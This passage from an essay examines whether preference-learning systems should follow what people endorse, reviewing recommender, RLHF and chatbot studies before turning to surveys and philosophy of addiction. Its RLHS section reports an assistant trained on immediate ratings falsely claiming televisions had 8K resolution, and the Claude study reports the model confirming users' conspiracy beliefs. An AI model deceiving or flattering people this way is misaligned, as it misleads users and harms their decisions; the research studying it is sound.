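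People may be least reliable about their meta-preferences. According to the essay, people often make statements about how to reason about their values that "would be disastrous if implemented". Someone may sincerely say that his values should all follow from one simple principle, without noticing that this would discard most of what he cares about. Armstrong's weights give some protection, because many strong ordinary preferences can outweigh a careless principle. But the more the system relies on this protection, the less the person's views about his own desires contribute to the result.

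Armstrong accepts that the system constructs the final utility function. There may be no fact about what the person "really" prefers for it to discover. He also expects people to resist the result, since they tend to dislike being told what they truly want and might reject any answer simply because a machine produced it. He suggests involving them in the construction to make them more willing to accept it, and considers whether a system with a safe enough result might subtly steer their preferences towards it. A person steered in this way might endorse the result, but the drug user whose hypnotist made him glad of his habit also endorses it, so endorsement alone may not show what someone truly prefers.

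## What happens when systems follow what people endorse?

To compare a system that follows people's behaviour with one that follows what they endorse, researchers usually have to collect people's views themselves. The questions they use vary widely, and few are directly about whether people endorse one of their own desires.

### News articles people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared recommendations based on what people actually want with recommendations based on what they would ideally want. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to read it. They also rated how likely they were to read it now and to save it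 for later.

The researchers used these answers to train two sets of models. One set predicted how much a person would actually want to read each of ten articles, and the other how much they would ideally want to. Both used the person's read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42 articles. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated those 42 articles and received one recommendation each. Depending on the group, it was the article with the highest predicted actual preference, the one with the highest predicted ideal preference, or a random one.

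Both kinds of personalized recommendations did better than random ones on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two sets of models picked different articles. The figures are averages on seven-point scales, except in the first and last rows.

| | Recommendation based on actual preference | Recommendation based on ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
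| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People were less keen to open the articles they would ideally read, and enjoyed them less, but thought they had gained more from them. A hedonist judging only by the enjoyment scores would choose the system that followed actual preferences.

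The benefit is easy to overstate because participants reported it right after reading one article, and nobody checked later whether they were better off. The system based on ideals was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the other was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Readers might say the tips had made them better off even if they never acted on them.

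When the researchers simulated recommendations for the first group of participants, the models of actual and ideal preferences recommended different articles for about half of them. For those participants, switching to the ideal recommendation lowered the actual preference rating by 4 points, from 57 to 52 after rounding, and raised the ideal rating by 15, from 50 to 65. That is a good exchange, but it might be a worse one for ordinary articles, because the researchers chose these ten partly for the large differences between people's actual and ideal preferences.

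Khambatta and colleagues describe an ideal preference as one a person desires to hold, which makes it a second-order desire. But the question they asked was less specific than this definition. Someone asked what she would "ideally" want to read may name what she thinks she ought to read, or what would be useful for her job. The answers show at most what people actually approved of, and the procedure didn't require anyone to reflect.

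The experiment suggests a practical way around part of the identifiability problem. The system had no statements of ideals from the 6,488 participants, so it interpreted their ratings using the first group's statements. This works only if people who give similar ratings also have similar ideals. That may be roughly true for news articles, although the models' top choice was among a person's top three out of ten only a little over half the time. The approach would fail for drug users who behave identically but feel differently about their drug use.

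### Tweets people say they want to see

In April 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of response, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, examined whether users wanted what this ranking gave them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of them. For comparison, they collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

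Overall, users liked the ranked tweets slightly better than the recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18). The ranked political tweets were also much angrier (by 0.75), and ranked tweets in general expressed more hostility towards the other political side. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranking than without it. The ranking therefore increases time spent while showing people political tweets they like less, although they slightly prefer its selections overall.

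Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline that followed endorsement more closely. They scored each person's roughly twenty tweets 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the person wanted more like them, and kept the top ten. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own. But it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side, and less hostile by dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

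One explanation is that people had little else to choose from, since the engagement ranking had picked about half the tweets. They might welcome polite tweets from their opponents if they saw any. Another explanation is that many people approve of their partisanship when they think about it. Milli and colleagues consider this possible because research on Facebook found the opposite pattern for race and religion, where following stated preferences reduced bias towards people's own groups.

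They also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without showing people more tweets from their own. It may be a good rule, but it comes from the designers' view of what is good for public life, not from what users said they wanted.

Participants in this study made about twenty quick judgements in a row. They said what they wanted from Twitter in general, away from a live feed, which is calmer than clicking but falls well short of reflective endorsement. A user who reads angry tweets every night might answer "no" because he wishes he didn't want them, or because he has never noticed that he does.

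### Values and replies on X

A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), asked people about their values instead of particular posts. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They measured how important each person considered 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. They then calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

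People's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values expressed by the accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted from among those accounts' posts. The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a replication. Both groups mistakenly thought, on average, that the ranking favoured their values a little, so a survey asking users whether their feed suited them would have missed much of the mismatch.

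The study found that some behaviour matched people's stated values quite well, which is its most useful result for preference learners. The values expressed in posts that people liked or reposted correlated with their own at between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlations were close to zero, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who replied to argue with posts she disliked might therefore have been shown more of them and replied to those as well.

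Epstein and colleagues present this feedback loop as a hypothesis, and their evidence for it is thin. They observed people's engagement for 24 hours and had 961 labelled events from 149 people. Only about 65 of those events seem to have been replies. A person may also endorse seeing posts that conflict with her values. For example, a woman who values tolerance may think that answering intolerant posts is the best thing she does online. Her replies would count as misaligned in this study even though she endorses them.

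If the explanation is right, a platform could bring its feed closer to people's values by giving replies less weight, without surveying anyone. Likes and reposts are deliberate choices about what to recommend to others, and a learner can treat them as weak evidence of endorsement.

### Preferences people form in conversation

In a conversation, unlike on a rating scale, a system can ask people for their reasons and suggest considerations they have missed. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built such a procedure around OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5. In the first of two studies, 21 people at the University of Waterloo had to teach the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. They watched a simulated farm worker move around a small grid of orchards, collecting apples and sometimes garbage.

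The system first shows the person a few varied examples and asks for a judgement and an explanation of each. The language model then guesses which features the person is relying on and proposes others to consider. The person replies, and can go back and change the earlier answers. When her view has settled, the system looks for the new example that it is least sure how she would judge. With p for the probability it gives to "respectful" and q for "disrespectful", its uncertainty is

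U = 1 − |p − q|

An example with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 scores 0.2, while one with p = q = 0.5 scores 1, so the system asks about the second. The language model then judges new cases given the whole conversation.

Participants then labelled 50 scenarios themselves. The system predicted their labels with 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for a version that had examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on this measure. In the second study, nine people judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another, and the figures were 65 and 53 per cent. The second difference is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 27 percentage points.

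The dialogue may have helped people express standards they already had, or it may have given them new ones. Five participants in the first study said in interviews that they had rethought what respect meant after the system suggested alternatives. Since everyone labelled the scenarios after the dialogue, either explanation could account for the higher accuracy. The influence was probably harmless here, because there was nothing to gain from using GPT-3.5 to steer participants towards a particular definition of respect on a toy farm. A shopping assistant that used the same kind of dialogue could steer customers towards the products it sold.

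More data could also make up for the lack of reflection. In the car study, a small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels reached 79 per cent accuracy without any conversation. The dialogue system used only six examples, so its advantage is that it needs fewer examples from each person.

Of the procedures compared so far, this one comes closest to actual endorsement after reflection, although the dialogues averaged only about 16 to 18 minutes. But the participants reflected on how a machine should behave, not on desires of their own that they might wish to lose. Blair and colleagues measured how well the system predicted the participants' opinions and did not test whether acting on those opinions improved anyone's life.

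### Rating advice after the outcome is known

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the first model learns to give answers that the second rates highly. People usually make these comparisons before they know how the model's advice will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a model for making people optimistic.

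Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A set with it would be worth 1 to her and one without it −1, and the set in front of her has only a 0.1 chance of having it. If b is the probability she assigns to its having 8K and P is the real probability, then

value she expects = b · 1 + (1 − b) · (−1)

value to expect given the facts = P · 1 + (1 − P) · (−1)

An honest assistant leaves her with b = 0.1, so she expects −0.8 from buying the set and doesn't buy it. An assistant that assures her the set is 8K may raise b to 0.9, so that she expects 0.8 and rates the conversation highly. The second line is −0.8 whatever the assistant tells her, so a rating based on it gives the assistant no reason to mislead her.

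Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome before collecting the rating. A simulated shopper talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy, a language model generates what happens next, and the shopper gives a rating based on that outcome. When they trained assistants on immediate ratings instead, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell. One of these assistants claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When they trained with simulated hindsight, both satisfaction and real value rose.

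Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants on 200 people, half of whom used each version. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked the assistant about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the item, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

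| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are nearly the same, so a company that collected only those could not have known that one assistant was misleading its customers. This is strong evidence against treating immediate approval as endorsement, at least when people ask for facts they can't check.

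It tells us less about desires that people disown. The experimenters assigned the shopping goals, so participants didn't have to consider whether they endorsed them, and buyers' regret came from false beliefs about products. The method applies the modest standard that a preference counts once the person's factual mistakes have been corrected. That would help Nora, the smoker who believed that light cigarettes were safer, but only if the simulation ran far enough ahead. She would give a good rating if it stopped after the cigarette, but might not if it included lung disease thirty years later. Hindsight would give no new facts to Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who already knows what the drug will do to him.

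### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less true to her own values, or her actions less consistent with those values. By values they mean lasting principles, not momentary preferences.

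A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as a user handing the assistant one personal decision after another. Another version of Claude classified the conversations. In a test, more than 95 per cent of its classifications were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient criterion on a four-level scale. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8 per cent.

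In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also found that a model trained to predict human preferences, with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as explicit aims, sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering of two answers. They suggest that training on short-term preferences may be at fault, but allow that people may have a lasting wish to defer. Someone who is happy to let an assistant write her awkward emails, and would still be happy about it next year, has lost nothing by her own standards.

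The clearest cases of regret came from people who sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners, former partners or relatives. Some came back to say they had regretted it instantly, or that "it wasn't me". They disowned their actions much as Frankfurt describes. Signs that someone had acted against their values appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could count only people who expressed regret in the same conversation.

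Most people whose beliefs Claude had distorted expressed no regret. Some had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them, which led them to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. Most still believed what Claude had confirmed, and some thanked it. They resemble the drug user whose hypnotist made him glad of his habit, because the influence that harmed them also produced their approval. A system that relied on regret to detect harm would respond to the badly worded text message but miss the delusion.

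### Stated aims and evidence

Developers have begun to write endorsement into their instructions for language models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude. Its test for reliance on Claude is whether the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. The endorsement is hypothetical, so Claude has to estimate it from what it knows about the person. A programmer who asks for finished code probably doesn't want to learn to write it. But a man who asks Claude what to say at every turn of an argument with his wife might be dismayed by his reliance if he read all the requests together.

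Anthropic also claims in the preface that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves, but a statement of intentions cannot establish cause and effect. According to an article in Lawfare, the constitution's significance depends partly on how much it changes the model's behaviour. Even a large effect would not show that people rely on Claude only in ways they endorse, because Claude could try to apply the test and often guess wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected their main sample a month before Anthropic published the document, so their figures can't show whether it helped.

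A proper test would randomly assign people to assistants trained with and without the instruction, follow them for months, and then ask them to look back on how they had used the assistant. It would also measure outcomes that don't depend on their opinion of it, such as whether they could still do the work alone. None of these studies of recommenders and language models did anything close to this. Participants typically reported their satisfaction within minutes, after one article, one purchase or a few dozen posts. None of the studies recruited people because they were addicted, although the unwilling addict is the case that makes endorsement attractive as a standard. Preferring a scandal to finance tips is a mild conflict by comparison, and a method that handles it well might still fail someone whose craving returns every few hours.

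### Values and roles instead of preferences

Some researchers think that measuring endorsed preferences more accurately would not be enough. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that rankings of options describe too little of what people care about, and that systems need a richer representation of values to tell lasting values from passing preferences and apply those values to new situations.

In the farm study, Blair and colleagues found twelve features behind people's judgements of respect. One participant looked only at whether the worker stayed in its own orchard, while others considered as many as seven features. Two people could approve of the same action for different reasons, and a system that recorded only their approval could not predict what either would say if the worker left its orchard to clear a neighbour's garbage. If they had also explained their reasons, the system could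 try applying those reasons to the new case.

People may be worse at explaining their judgements than at making them. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) draws on decades of psychological research to argue that people know the results of their intuitive decisions, such as that one plate of nachos is better than another, but often don't know how they reached them. It therefore rejects relying on stated preferences alone, and recommends combining them with behaviour and indirect signs of a person's state of mind, such as search queries and how fast someone interacts with a system. The objection applies even more strongly to articulated values, because a person who invents a reason for a sound choice may mislead a system that relies on that reason.

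*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes instead that a system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone the role affects should have a part in agreeing on those norms. One argument for this is that a preference can survive any amount of reflection and still be unacceptable. Many of the Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study apparently wanted to read attacks on their political opponents, but those opponents have a stake in the matter too. Professions already work this way. A doctor considers what her patients want, but she also follows medical norms about when to refuse, when to ask again and what she must disclose.

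Role-based norms are also easier to apply when a system knows little about a person, because it doesn't have to guess what she would conclude after long reflection. But someone has to settle the norms, and people who disagree with them may find the system as overbearing as an official who follows the rules. The norms also don't establish what a person truly prefers. An assistant following them might offer every drug user accurate information about the risks and a way to get help, which could be the right policy whether the user hates his habit, is glad of it or has never thought about it.

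## What do addicted people themselves endorse?

Frankfurt's unwilling addict is hypothetical, and his importance for a preference learner depends partly on how many real people resemble him. If nearly everyone with an addiction wanted to lose the craving, a learner could assume that each new user with an addiction did too, and it would rarely be wrong. Surveys of smokers seem at first to support that assumption.

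### Regret, wanting to quit and needing treatment

In late 2002, researchers telephoned more than 8,000 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They asked whether the smokers agreed that they would not have started if they had to do it over again. According to *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (2004), about 90 per cent agreed, and the figure was almost the same in each country.

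A later American survey found less regret with a different question. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017) analysed the answers of 1,331 smokers who were asked in 2014 whether they would start smoking if they could choose again, with "don't know" as an option. About 71.5 per cent said no, 21 per cent didn't know and 8 per cent said yes. In the telephone survey, 91 per cent of the American smokers had expressed regret, so the drop is about the same size as the share who answered "don't know". Some people who agree with a ready-made statement of regret may have no settled view. But the wording may not explain the whole difference, because the surveys were twelve years apart and the later one used a web panel.

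Most smokers also say they want to quit. Only 13.4 per cent of those in the 2014 survey had no desire to. Fewer intend to quit soon. According to *Factors Associated with Quit Intentions among Adult Smokers in South Korea*, 66.4 per cent of Korean smokers in 2020 intended to quit at some point, but only 35.4 per cent within six months. In other surveys, the six-month figure was 33 per cent in the United States and 10 per cent in Germany.

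Treatment figures seem to suggest the opposite. SAMHSA, the US government's health agency for addiction, estimates that 48.4 million Americans aged 12 or over, or 16.8 per cent, had a substance use disorder in 2024. In its 2022 and 2023 National Surveys on Drug Use and Health, 14.4 per cent of adults with such a disorder had received treatment in the past year. Of the rest, only 5.5 per cent thought they needed it. This implies that about four in five adults with a disorder neither received treatment nor saw a need for it.

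These results are compatible because the questions differ. Regret about starting is a judgement about a past choice, so a woman of seventy may wish she had never smoked and still think she would lose more than she gained by stopping now. In the 2014 survey, 61.8 per cent of smokers had not tried to quit in the past year, so at least a third of all smokers surveyed both regretted starting and had made no recent attempt to stop.

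Wanting to quit is a desire about future behaviour. A smoker may want to stop because cigarettes have become expensive, without objecting to the craving itself. Seeing no need for treatment is even further from endorsement. A drinker may expect to stop without help, doubt that treatment works, or not regard his drinking as a problem. He may also be right that he needs no treatment, since a diagnosis requires only two of eleven listed symptoms. Henden (2023), in *Addiction and autonomy*, uses "severe" only for people with six or more.

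None of these surveys asked whether people wanted their desire for the drug to be the one that moved them, which is the question Frankfurt's distinction depends on. The regret figures do suggest a rough upper limit on how many smokers are willing addicts in his sense. Someone who is delighted to be addicted would presumably start again, and only about 8 per cent of the smokers in the 2014 survey said they would. The limit would be higher if many of those who answered "don't know" were content with smoking, or if some people claimed regret because they thought they should.

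Only 14.9 per cent of the smokers without regret said they thought a lot about how smoking might harm their health, compared with 48.3 per cent of those with regret. Thinking about the harm may produce regret, or regret may lead people to dwell on the harm, and the survey data can't show which. Even so, a learner should hesitate to treat a lack of regret as endorsement on reflection.

### Wanting without liking

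A smoker can crave cigarettes that she no longer enjoys and thinks she would be better off without. In *The Addict in Us all*, Dill and Holton (2014) explain this using the "incentive salience" theory of the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge.

When an animal eats something rewarding, its brain releases dopamine, which creates a lasting disposition to want that food. Seeing the food again, or anything associated with it, then triggers a desire for it. The animal doesn't have to believe the food will be pleasant. Researchers have separated desire from pleasure in rats by measuring pleasure from their facial movements and desire from how hard they work to get something. Rats with artificially raised dopamine worked much harder, even for things that gave them no pleasure. Rats with genetically reduced dopamine didn't work for things that would have given them a lot of pleasure.

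Addictive drugs raise dopamine directly. Dill and Holton compare this to making someone see stars by hitting him on the head instead of showing him the sky. The resulting desire is far stronger than any pleasure from the drug would justify. It can outlast withdrawal by years, so that an old friend or a familiar street corner brings the craving back.

Craving is separate from judgement as well as from pleasure. Dill and Holton contrast it with what they call cognitive desires, which depend on a person's reasons. Someone looking forward to a new gadget who then reads that it is badly made stops wanting it, without having to resist anything. A smoker who learns something new about lung disease may still crave a cigarette just as much. Cravings also differ from habits like nail-biting, because people can often override a habit once they notice what they are doing, whereas noticing a craving doesn't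 remove its force.

The evidence for this mechanism is less direct in people than in rats, but Dill and Holton argue that it best explains how human cravings work, particularly their dependence on cues and their insensitivity to beliefs. They think the same system produces ordinary appetites, so it doesn't set addicts completely apart. When rats can choose between cocaine and sugar, about 90 per cent choose the sugar, although sugar is not known to raise dopamine in the direct way that drugs do. For Dill and Holton, an addict's craving is abnormal in its origin and its strength.

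If the incentive salience theory is right, a learner that measured a drug's pleasure by how hard people work to get it would often overestimate the pleasure. But the learner couldn't use the theory to determine whether a person endorses the craving. A rat can want something it doesn't like, and on Frankfurt's view rats have no second-order volitions. The theory explains how a craving can persist in someone who rejects it, but the same craving could also persist in someone who welcomes it.

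### Are addictive desires just strong desires?

In "A Liberal Account of Addiction" (2010), the philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu describe addictions as "strong appetites toward pleasure". According to Kennett, Matthews and Snoek (2013), in *Pleasure and Addiction*, they claim that addictive desires are simply strong, regular appetites, and that we do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them or whether he acts autonomously when he takes the drug.

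Foddy and Savulescu point out that sugar and gambling also change the brain's reward pathways, yet nobody thinks eating sugar regularly is a brain disease. Most addicts give up by age 35, and some stop or cut down for ordinary reasons such as pregnancy, which would be surprising if they could not help themselves. They also argue that people have a strong motive to misdescribe their drug use, because admitting they enjoy it invites contempt and saying they can't stop may get them sympathy.

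This last argument directly challenges the surveys of regret. Kennett and colleagues mention a psychiatrist, Theodore Dalrymple, whose patients told him about suffering and helplessness but talked to one another in the hallway about pleasure. Henden, Melberg and Røgeberg (2013), in *Addiction*, cite evidence that drug users describe their loss of control differently depending on who is asking. In the four-country survey, smokers who thought smoking was socially unacceptable were more likely to express regret. Disapproval may have made these smokers regret smoking, or only made them more likely to say they did.

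Kennett and colleagues reply with interviews of 69 people who were dependent on opioids or alcohol. They told the participants that they were philosophers interested in their stories, not clinicians. Some participants asked whether the interviewers wanted the socially accepted explanation or what the participants really thought. But what addicts tell their friends isn't necessarily more honest than what they tell clinicians. One participant said that "when you've been clean for six months everyone wants to give you a shot". An addict may also be sincere with both audiences, if a drinking companion reminds him of the pleasure of drinking and a doctor reminds him of the harm to his liver.

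Participants described pleasure in very different ways. Some said it had always been their main reason for using, and gave hedonism as their most important value on a questionnaire, but they tended to think the drug was spoiling the pleasurable life they wanted. One young woman often went to festivals but drank so much that she couldn't remember many of them. Other participants had enjoyed the drug at first and then stopped enjoying it. A man who remembered good times drinking in his twenties, thirties and forties said he now drank "for drinking sake". Others had never enjoyed their drug, including a woman who took heroin to feel normal.

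Kennett and colleagues use these accounts to distinguish addiction from ordinary weakness of will.

| | Wants it | Likes it | Thinks it best to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on a diet who eats chocolate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone who takes heroin to end withdrawal | Yes | Only the relief | No |
| Someone who drinks "for drinking sake" | Yes | No | No |
| Someone content with a drug they enjoy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

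The dieter gives in to something she likes, so her behaviour is easy to understand. The drinker in the third row neither enjoys drinking nor thinks it best to drink, but drinks anyway. Kennett and colleagues think the clearest cases of this kind are compulsions.

Foddy and Savulescu can treat relief as a reward, and Kennett and colleagues agree that it explains some drug use. A defender could add that even the man who drinks for drinking's sake must get some reward, or he would not drink. Kennett and colleagues answer that "reward" would then mean only whatever moved him, and the claim could never be false. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that all addicts pursue pleasure, but it does less to remove the worry about stigma, since people may misreport their pleasures to philosophers too. The interviews also don't show how common each pattern is among addicts in general.

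Addicts' response to incentives is weaker evidence against compulsion than it looks. Foddy and Savulescu argue that addicts are not compelled, since they respond to good reasons to stop. Henden and colleagues object that this equates compulsion with an irresistible desire, which is not how clinicians use the word. Therapists treat compulsive hand-washers by having them pat a dog, say, and then wait longer and longer before washing. This could not work if the patients were literally unable to resist. On this view, a compulsion makes resisting much harder than it is for other people, but not impossible. So if a man stops drinking for his daughter's wedding, a learner should not conclude from this that he endorses his drinking.

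### Between willing and unwilling

Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts each have a settled attitude to their craving, but many of the interviewees did not. One participant told Kennett and colleagues: "I love using; I just don't like the shit that comes with it." He said he would still be using if he could do it successfully. He objects to the drug's consequences, not to his desire for it. If a learner asked whether he wanted to quit, he might say yes, but a treatment that removed his craving would take away something he loves. He would presumably prefer a harmless supply.

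Another participant said his two years on heroin were among the best of his life and he would never regret them, but he had stopped because of the harm it was doing. He approves of his past desire without wanting it back. He would look like a willing addict in a survey about regret alone and an unwilling one in a survey about quitting.

Other addicted people have given up hoping for a different life. Henden reports Matthews and Kennett's suggestion that many addicts agree with everyone else about what makes a good life, but after years of failed attempts have concluded that they can't have one. A man like this may never complain about his drug use, and on Frankfurt's later view he may even have made the desire his own. But this doesn't show that he prefers the drug to the life he has given up on. A learner would find out more by asking what he would choose if he had a job and somewhere to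 live than by asking whether he wants to stop.

For some people, drug use is also part of who they are. One woman in the interviews called herself a "willing addict" and said that all she had ever wanted to be was an addict. Kennett and colleagues connect this with her standing in a family that used and sold drugs, where she could get any prescription medicine she wanted since before she was an adult. She seems to have valued this position more than the pleasures of the drugs. Others saw that giving up drugs would mean leaving nearly everyone they knew. Someone in this situation could want to lose the craving and keep the life that goes with it, or the reverse.

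For *Metaphor as a cognitive and relational tool for self-narrating experience of addiction* (2025), Altavilla, Mazzaggio and colleagues interviewed 63 patients at Italian addiction services and counted the metaphors they used. Earlier research had often found people describing a divided self, with one part wanting the drug and another resisting. Altavilla and colleagues looked for seven kinds of metaphor, including the divided self, but the metaphors that stood out described addiction as a thing or a movement, particularly when patients defined addiction or explained how theirs began.

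In an American study, people on methadone spoke of "taking" and "choosing" drugs but described recovery as something that happened to them. Their metaphors included being "rescued by an angel" and methadone as "liquid handcuffs". This nearly reverses Frankfurt's picture, in which the craving is the outside force. A learner that searched people's language for signs of which desires they identify with could easily get the answer backwards, because someone may describe his drug use in the active voice without endorsing it.

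### Shame and the people who feel none

In *The Shame of Addiction*, Flanagan (2013) thinks that nearly all addicts reject something about their condition. He proposes that addiction consists of two failures. An addict fails to control her behaviour, because she decides not to use and then uses. She also fails to live up to her own standards for a good life, and she is ashamed of both failures. He considers this shame part of addiction, not just an effect of it. The shame need not involve blame, because she can be disappointed in herself, and others can feel sympathy, without anyone being angry with her.

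If Flanagan is right, a learner could treat a person's addiction as strong evidence that it violates the person's own standards. The philosopher Hanna Pickard, who has also worked with patients, objected in correspondence that some addicts feel no shame. People with schizoid personality disorder may not want friends or family and may have a "relationship" with a drug instead. Others are so grandiose that they can hardly imagine having done wrong.

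Flanagan makes the objection stronger before answering it. He adds the customers of the Bombay opium dens in Jeet Thayil's *Narcopolis* (2012), who have almost no other options and do not care that they are addicted. He also adds Lawrence Osborne, whose memoir *The Wet and the Dry* (2013) describes travelling through Muslim countries in the hope that their laws will make him drink less, which they don't. Flanagan finds some shame even in Osborne, who is often embarrassed by his blackouts. But he accepts that the opium smokers may feel none, and that they may have nothing to be ashamed of if their world offers no better life. He limits his theory to places where people have several lives worth choosing, and excludes people with severe personality disorders.

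These exceptions make the theory more plausible but less useful to a learner. Flanagan says that a heavy drinker who could stop if he decided to is not an addict, so the theory does not apply to him. To use the theory, a learner would have to know whether a person could stop, whether he has a severe personality disorder and what other lives are open to him. A learner who could find out all this could probably also find out what the person thinks of his drug use.

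Shame is also an uncertain sign of what someone endorses. For Flanagan, it means failing to "pass one's own survey", but people can feel ashamed of breaking standards they do not accept. A man who grew up in a strict family may be ashamed of drinking two glasses of wine even though he thinks that amount is reasonable. A learner that took his shame as rejection of the drinking would attribute his parents' standards to him.

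### Contented users

Henden thinks Foddy and Savulescu are right that many addicts are probably willing. He cites an estimate from 2006 that 21.1 million Americans needed treatment for substance use but were not getting it, and that only 4.5 per cent of them saw a need for it. He takes this to show that for many addicts the difficulty may be motivating themselves to try to stop, rather than controlling themselves when they try. The similar figure for 2022 and 2023 suggests that this share has changed little. But people may see no need for treatment for many other reasons, including resignation, so neither figure can show how many are glad to be addicted.

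Studies of patients have the opposite weakness. Altavilla and colleagues interviewed only people in treatment, and people who are happy with a drug have little reason to go to a clinic. Flanagan gives the example of a heroin user who can afford reliably pure doses. Such a user may avoid many of the troubles that bring others to a doctor, so researchers who recruit through clinics are unlikely to meet him. Kennett and colleagues say that some people called addicts have autonomously chosen a life centred on the pleasures of drugs, although most of their own participants did not describe themselves that way. A learner with many users should therefore expect some of them to be willing addicts, even if it cannot estimate how many.

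Frankfurt thought that the willing addict may be responsible for taking his drug but the unwilling addict is not, although neither can resist it. Sripada (2017) defends both verdicts in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*. The two addicts have equally little control, so if only the willing one is responsible, it must be because his drug use expresses who he is.

McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, explains the theory behind this, which comes from an earlier paper by Sripada. A person's deep self consists of what he cares about. Someone who cares about getting high is drawn to it for its own sake, tends to judge it good, is happy or sad depending on how it goes, and would feel a loss if he stopped caring about it. The willing addict, unlike the unwilling one, cares about the drug in this way.

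McConnell objects that many people who are struggling to recover also care about getting high. They would miss it, and they still think it is wonderful. Sripada's theory would make them responsible for their relapses, which seems harsh when their lives are so miserable. As one remedy, McConnell suggests that people are less responsible for acting on a care that conflicts with most of their other cares.

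Even if Sripada's verdicts are correct, they concern blame, not welfare. Someone could be fully responsible for a choice that ruins his life, so we can't infer from the verdicts what a preference learner should do.

### What should a learner do for a willing addict?

Suppose the man who uses a drug on 27 days out of 30, and is glad that he does, asks a shopping assistant to keep him supplied. He has no false beliefs about the drug and has thought about his habit for years. The assistant could accept his endorsement and order the drug, treating him like a man who rides a motorcycle every weekend, knows it is dangerous, and judges it worth the risk.

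The best argument for this answer is that nobody has a better claim than the man himself to decide which pleasures are worth the harm they do. A designer who distrusts his endorsement because the drug is disreputable has replaced his values with respectable ones. Foddy and Savulescu warn against this bias, and the worry about stigma supports them, since a contented drug user may already have trouble being believed. The answer is also the only one that applies the standard of reflective endorsement consistently. A learner that sides with the unwilling addict because of what he thinks about his own craving can't ignore the willing addict's opinion just because he approves of his.

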